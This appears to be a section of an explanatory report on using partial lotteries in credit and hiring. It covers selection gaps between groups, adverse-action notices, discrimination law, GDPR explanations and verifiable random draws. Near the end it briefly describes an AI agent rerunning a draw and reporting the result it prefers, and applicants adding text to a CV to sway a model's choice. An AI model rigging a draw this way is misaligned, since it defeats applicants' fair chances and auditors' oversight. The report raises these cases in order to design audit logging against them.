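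Surveys that ask people to choose between a lottery and expert judgment may miss this distinction. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 15,380 people in 14 countries on whether a lottery or an expert committee should allocate COVID-19 vaccines. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) had parents compare a predictive algorithm for allocating scarce school resources with lotteries, professional judgment, administrative rules and requests from families.

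A partial lottery combines methods that these experiments compare. During the pandemic, some places in the United States held vaccine lotteries within priority groups, so chance decided only among people officials had already ranked equally. A parent who would hate to see a lottery replace a school counselor might still accept a lottery between two children the counselor considers equally in need.

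### Gaps between groups

A partial lottery can narrow a gap in selection rates between groups but usually won't close it. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B compete for 60 places, and group A's scores are higher on average.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the cutoff | 20 | 10 |
| Just above | 20 | 10 |
| Just below | 15 | 15 |
| Well below | 45 | 65 |

A fixed cutoff selects 40 people from group A and 20 from group B. A partial lottery accepts the 30 people with the highest scores and draws the other 30 places from the 60 people near the cutoff. On average, it selects

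20 + 35/2 = 37.5 people from group A, and

10 + 25/2 = 22.5 people from group B.

The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 15. Some gap remains because group A still has more people well above the cutoff and more people in the draw. Giving all 200 applicants the same chance would close the gap, but it would mean ignoring the scores.

The gap narrowed because group B made up a larger share of the people just below the cutoff than of those just above it. A lottery can also widen the gap. If each group had 15 people just above the cutoff, but group A had 25 just below it and group B had 5, the fixed rule would select 35 people from group A and 25 from group B. The lottery would select 40 and 20 on average, doubling the gap. An organization should calculate the effect from its own scores before it claims a lottery will help a disadvantaged group.

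Nor does a lottery correct a model that underrates everyone in group B. Finding and removing the bias would help them more.

### Where lots are out of place

Broome's argument applies to scarce goods that people cannot share. Hooker notes that people with equal claims may be able to use something together, take turns with it, or sell it and split the money. Similarly, someone with $600 who owes one person $400 and another $800 should normally pay them $200 and $400. Drawing lots to decide which creditor to pay first would be less fair. A lender with limited funds might be able to offer two equally deserving borrowers smaller loans instead of choosing one at random.

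It is also wrong to decide by lot whether someone is guilty of a crime. Jain and colleagues point out that defendants do not compete for a limited number of acquittals. Each has a right to a decision based on the evidence in their own case. A court that convicted people at random whenever the evidence was evenly balanced would treat them unjustly, even though they all had equal chances.

Choosing whom to investigate is different, because an authority can check only some people and being checked is a burden. Broome discusses a similar case, in which a commander must choose one soldier for a dangerous mission. If all the soldiers have an equal claim to stay behind, fairness favors drawing lots, although Broome accepts that sending the person most likely to succeed may matter more. A tax authority can use a lottery to choose which of many similar returns to audit, but its verdict on each return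 has to depend on what the audit finds.

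## Explaining, proving and legally defending a random decision

Someone who loses a random draw may accept that it was a fair way to decide but still want a reason for the refusal and some proof that nobody rigged the draw. Both are harder to provide for a random decision than for one made under a fixed rule.

### What published odds let people predict

Applicants can know a randomized rule exactly and still not know what the decision will be. On the ramp described earlier, an applicant who scores 50 has a two-thirds chance of approval. If the lender publishes those odds, applicants at 50 know their chance of getting the loan but not whether they can put down a deposit on a house. Under a secret fixed cutoff, an applicant's score already determines the outcome, but applicants cannot predict it because they don't know the cutoff.

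The uncertainty falls mostly on the applicants. If 900 people apply with a score of 50, the lender can expect to approve 600, and 95 percent of the time the number will be within about 28 of that. The lender can therefore plan its budget, but each applicant faces a one-in-three chance of rejection. Holding the draw as soon as applications close at least gives rejected applicants time to apply elsewhere.

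Applicants also learn less about themselves from a refusal on the ramp than from one under a fixed cutoff. Suppose an applicant knows only that their score is equally likely to be 48, 49, 50 or 51, and that people at 50 and above will repay. With a fixed cutoff of 50, a refusal means the score was 48 or 49. On the ramp, a refused applicant has a one-in-six chance of having scored 50, in which case the lender has turned away a good borrower. The lender can restore the lost information by disclosing the score and the odds.

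Randomization also makes mistakes and favoritism harder to spot. If a lender follows a fixed rule, a refused applicant who learns that someone with the same record got a loan has good evidence that something went wrong. A lottery routinely produces such differences by chance. Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that any outcome a random process could have produced is consistent with its design. For example, a single tails doesn't prove that someone cheated, even with a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100.

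### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles rejected credit applicants to a statement of reasons. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the law, Regulation B, sets out the details. A lender that refuses a completed consumer application must, within 30 days of receiving it, either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, and may not leave out a principal one.

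Neither the rule nor its official commentary mentions lenders that draw lots, so it is unsettled what such a lender must write. Suppose an applicant at 50 loses the draw. The lender could write "You were not selected in a random draw," which is true but gives no information about the applicant's record and closely resembles the forbidden statement about a qualifying score. It could instead write "Short credit history," which is specific, but someone with the same credit history may have won, and the letter would omit the draw that decided the case.

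The nearest guidance concerns lenders that combine a score with human judgment. Some applications neither pass nor fail on the score and fall into what the CFPB calls a "gray band", where a person decides. If that person refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the personal review. By analogy, a lender with a lottery near its cutoff should disclose both parts of its decision:

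> Your score of 50 gave you a two-in-three chance of approval in a random draw, and you were not drawn. Your score was below the 51 needed for certain approval, mainly because of the length of your credit history and the balance on your existing debts.

The lender still has to choose which factors to name. One method the CFPB accepts is to name those on which the applicant did worst compared with people at or just above the minimum passing score. A ramp has no single passing score, since an applicant who scores 49 has some chance of a loan and one who scores 51 is certain to get one. For an applicant who scored 50, only the comparison with people at 51 makes sense, and it also shows what would guarantee a loan next time.

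Recent deregulation has not removed this duty. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but this did not change the regulation itself. The bureau's position had been that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but on other subjects.

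### Discrimination law in the United States

Those amendments mainly concerned *disparate impact*, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB concluded that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims, a question the Supreme Court has never decided. The change took effect in July 2026, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued in October to stop it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

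Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the theory still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act and to other loans under some state laws. The federal change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

Disparate-impact liability also survives in hiring. The Supreme Court recognized it in 1971 under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination. Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it, though workers can still sue employers themselves. In April 2025, an executive order directed agencies to eliminate such liability as far as possible. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints. The Federal Trade Commission ended its own enforcement in August 2026, as Berry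 (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

A lottery gives an employer little protection against such a suit. In the earlier example with two groups of 100, the fixed rule selected 40 from one group and 20 from the other, a ratio of 0.5. The partial lottery raised the ratio to 0.6, still well below the four-fifths mark. The employer would still have to justify the score that decided who entered the draw. An employer that doesn't use a lottery might have that held against it, because Title VII lets plaintiffs win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory practice that would have met its needs. It is unclear whether a court would accept a lottery as such a practice.

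Chance can also make a fair draw look discriminatory. Suppose an employer draws 20 names with equal odds from 50 men and 50 women. In about 45 percent of draws, one group's selection rate will be less than four fifths of the other's. The usual test also requires a statistically significant gap, which Bommasani and colleagues define as a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. About 8 percent of draws meet both conditions, with a split of 14 to 6 or worse. The employer's best answer would be a record showing that everyone had the same chance, though a court might still look only at who was selected.

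Drawing again until the result looks balanced would be a mistake. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the candidates' race, without strong evidence that using them would have made the city liable. An employer that threw out a draw because of the winners' race would face the same argument. It should check the expected selection rates before the draw, when it can still change the rule without knowing who would win.

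### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and lets those people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the assessor had actually applied to their data. The assessor could not meet this duty by providing a complex formula, but might meet it by explaining how different data would have changed the result. An assessor that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

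The Court did not consider deliberate randomization. If the same reasoning applies, a lender would have to disclose that it held a draw, because the draw is part of the procedure it actually applied. It could add that a score one point higher would have raised the applicant's chance from one in three to two in three. Disclosing the random number generator's code would explain very little.

The GDPR also gives many of these people the right to have a human review the decision. If reviewers could approve anyone who lost a draw and complained, complaining would give applicants a second chance and make the published odds wrong. A reviewer should therefore correct errors in the applicant's data or score but leave the draw alone. It is also unclear whether such a limited review would satisfy the GDPR.

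The EU's AI Act adds a right to have the organization explain what role an AI system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act has no specific provision on deliberate randomization. A company might argue that a simple draw isn't AI, but that argument would be hard to maintain when a model's score sets the odds.

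Braverman and Garg suggest that the law may require identical outcomes for identical applicants in some settings. The American and European provisions described here do not state this requirement. Kroll and colleagues describe a different standard, *procedural regularity*, which they trace partly to the constitutional right to due process. Under this standard, an organization must apply the same announced procedure to everyone and must not design it to disadvantage a particular person. A lottery can meet the standard if the organization can prove how it ran the draw.

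### How an organization could rig a draw

The simplest way to cheat is to repeat the draw until the favored applicants win. If three of a manager's friends each have an independent one-in-ten chance, all three will win about once in 1,000 draws. A computer can run that many in moments, and the manager can keep only the draw that all three friends won. The manager could also run one draw and then change the order of the applications so that the friends get the winning numbers.

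Insiders have rigged lotteries. Kroll and colleagues cite the case of an employee of the association that ran the American lottery game Hot Lotto, who installed software on the drawing computer and used it to buy winning tickets. Draws can also fail without fraud. The 1969 lottery that chose young men for military service by birthday favored some months over others, and the first results announced for the US diversity visa lottery for fiscal year 2012 were wrong because of a programming error.

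The diversity visa lottery gives about 50,000 people a year the right to live permanently in the United States. Some applicants suspect that the government picks winners it likes, so winners may face reprisals at home from people who think they secretly helped the Americans. When Kroll and colleagues examined the lottery, publishing its software would not have resolved these suspicions, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and running it again would have produced different winners.

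### A draw that anyone can check

Kroll and colleagues propose generating every random number in the draw from a single recorded seed. Anyone with the seed, the program and the list of cases can then repeat the draw exactly. A lender could use this method as follows.

1. It publishes the chance of approval at each score and the program that will run the draw.
2. It closes the list of applications, numbers them and publishes a *cryptographic commitment* to the list. This works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the list from it, but the lender cannot change the list later without anyone noticing.
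3. It names a future public random value as the seed, such as the first one that a particular service publishes after noon on Friday.
4. When the seed appears, the program combines it with each application number to produce a number between 0 and 1. The lender approves the application if that number is below the applicant's chance.
5. The lender opens the commitment to an auditor, or to the public if privacy allows, and anyone with the list can recompute the results.

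The records might look like this.

| Application | Score | Chance of approval | Number from the seed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 49 | 0.333 | 0.58 | Refused |
| 104 | 50 | 0.667 | 0.41 | Approved |
| 105 | 50 | 0.667 | 0.83 | Refused |
| 106 | 51 | 1 | 0.97 | Approved |

The order of the steps matters. If the lender knew the seed before closing the list, it could give a friend a winning application number. If it didn't specify in advance which published value it would use as the seed, it could wait for one that produced the result it wanted. A service that publishes a value every minute would give it 1,440 to choose from each day.

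An employer with a fixed number of places can take the applicants with the lowest numbers instead, provided all applicants have equal odds. If several employers use the same seed and the same identity numbers, each should add its own name to the calculation to keep the draws separate.

Saved numbers also make it easy to correct mistakes. Suppose the lender discovers that application 103 should have scored 50. Its number, 0.58, is below the corrected chance of 0.667, so the lender should approve it. Drawing a new number would give the applicant too high a chance of approval. They already had a one-in-three chance in the first draw, and a second draw at two in three would raise their overall chance to 78 percent.

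Because applicants may not want anyone to know they applied, Kroll and colleagues propose that the organization publish only commitments and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the program, list and results match without revealing the private data. Proving that every entry belongs to a real person is harder. If 50 people compete for 25 places and the organization adds ten fake entries, each real person's chance falls from 50 to 42 percent, and the fake entries win an average of about four places, which the organization can hand out.

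### Where the seed comes from

The seed should come from a source that no interested party can control or predict. Dice and numbered balls are easy to understand, but someone can weight the dice or chill certain balls so that the person drawing can recognize them by touch. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a *randomness beacon*, a public service that regularly publishes new random values. Some people distrust the beacon, as Kroll and colleagues explain, because NIST once approved a random number generator in which the National Security Agency had very likely planted a secret weakness.

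A beacon run by several organizations requires less trust in any one of them. The drand network, which Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and others launched in 2019, publishes a value every few seconds. Its members compute each value together, and no group below a set size can predict or produce one. Anyone can check a published value against the network's public key. A lender can name a future drand value as its seed without building anything.

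Kroll and colleagues prefer to mix several sources, such as a beacon, a number the organization chose earlier and an identifier for each applicant. The organization must commit to its number before it sees the others, because otherwise it could pick one that gives the result it wants. It must also be unable to back out, since a lender that could void one draw by claiming to have lost its number could raise a friend's chance from 33 to 56 percent. An overseer should therefore penalize the organization if its number is missing, and the rules should state beforehand how the draw will continue without it.

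### Draws that must stay secret for a while

A public seed is unsuitable for surprise checks because people could use it to predict whether they will be checked. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a solution for airport searches. Before the checkpoint opens, the security agency picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it. Officials then roll dice in public, and the agency adds the result to its secret number to get the day's key. A published function uses the key and each traveler's name to determine whether to search that person. At the end of the day, the agency reveals its secret number so travelers can verify their results.

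The secret number prevents a smuggler from calculating the result before joining the line, and the dice prevent the agency from choosing a secret number that targets or spares particular people. A tax authority or a company checking its AI system's work could use the same method, revealing the secret number only when the cases it covers are closed.

Sometimes the reason for a search must stay secret even afterward. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* describes a system that searches everyone on a watchlist and a random 5 percent of other travelers. Cryptography can prove to each traveler that their selection followed the rule without revealing which part applied. Because some searches are random, being searched is weak evidence of being on the list. If 1 percent of travelers are on the list, only about 17 percent of the people searched are on it.

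### Why a language model should not flip the coin

An organization that uses a language model to read applications cannot assume that the model would also pick a winner fairly at random. The model's choice depends on the probabilities it learned for the words "heads" and "tails", or for the candidates' names, and nothing guarantees that these are equal. Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg tested this in *How Random is Random?* (2024) by asking models for sequences of coin flips. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed nearly all the human biases the researchers tested for, often in exaggerated form, while the older GPT-3.5 was more random. Newer models may do better, but an organization would have to test each version and each wording of the request.

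Even a moderate bias can bring back correlated rejections. Suppose a model chooses between two equally good candidates and picks the one listed first 70 percent of the time. If ten employers use it with the candidates in the same order, the second candidate has a 2.8 percent chance of losing all ten choices, compared with 0.1 percent if each choice were a fair coin flip. If the employers set the temperature to zero, so the model always gives its most likely answer, the second candidate will almost certainly lose all ten.

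The bias may also depend on the case. A model that reads the applications before it flips the coin may favor certain names or backgrounds, and an applicant could add text to a CV to influence the choice. The organization could not publish the true odds because it wouldn't know them. An auditor also could not reliably repeat the flip because of the server variation described earlier.

The model should therefore produce only the score, and an ordinary program should run the draw. An AI agent may start that program, but the log must show that it did so only once and used the result. An agent that can rerun the program and report the result it prefers can rig the draw, just as a manager can.

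### What to log for auditors

An organization can use the seed to repeat the random draw, but rerunning the model does not always reproduce the score. Rounding differences can move a language model's score across a cutoff, so the organization should save the score it used, along with the applicant's data and the model version. It should also record the chance of acceptance, the seed, the number the seed produced and the result.

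A lottery would block research that depends on repeating decisions unless the vendor kept the formula for the odds. Bommasani and colleagues could test how applicants would have fared at hundreds of other positions because pymetrics's models always gave the same result for the same game data. With a lottery, researchers could do something similar by using the formula to calculate each applicant's chance at every position.

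Recorded probabilities also make it much easier to test for discrimination. Suppose an auditor submits two applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, and the rule gives them chances of 50 and 45 percent. The auditor can see the gap by comparing the two recorded probabilities. An auditor who sees only acceptances and refusals would need about 1,560 runs of each application to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

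An auditor should also check that the results match the recorded odds. If 1,000 applicants each have a two-in-three chance of winning, about 667 should win, and 95 percent of the time the total will be between about 638 and 696. A total of 720 would suggest a broken program or widespread cheating. If a manager had changed a single result to help a friend, the total would look normal, but the auditor could find the change by recomputing the draw from the seed.
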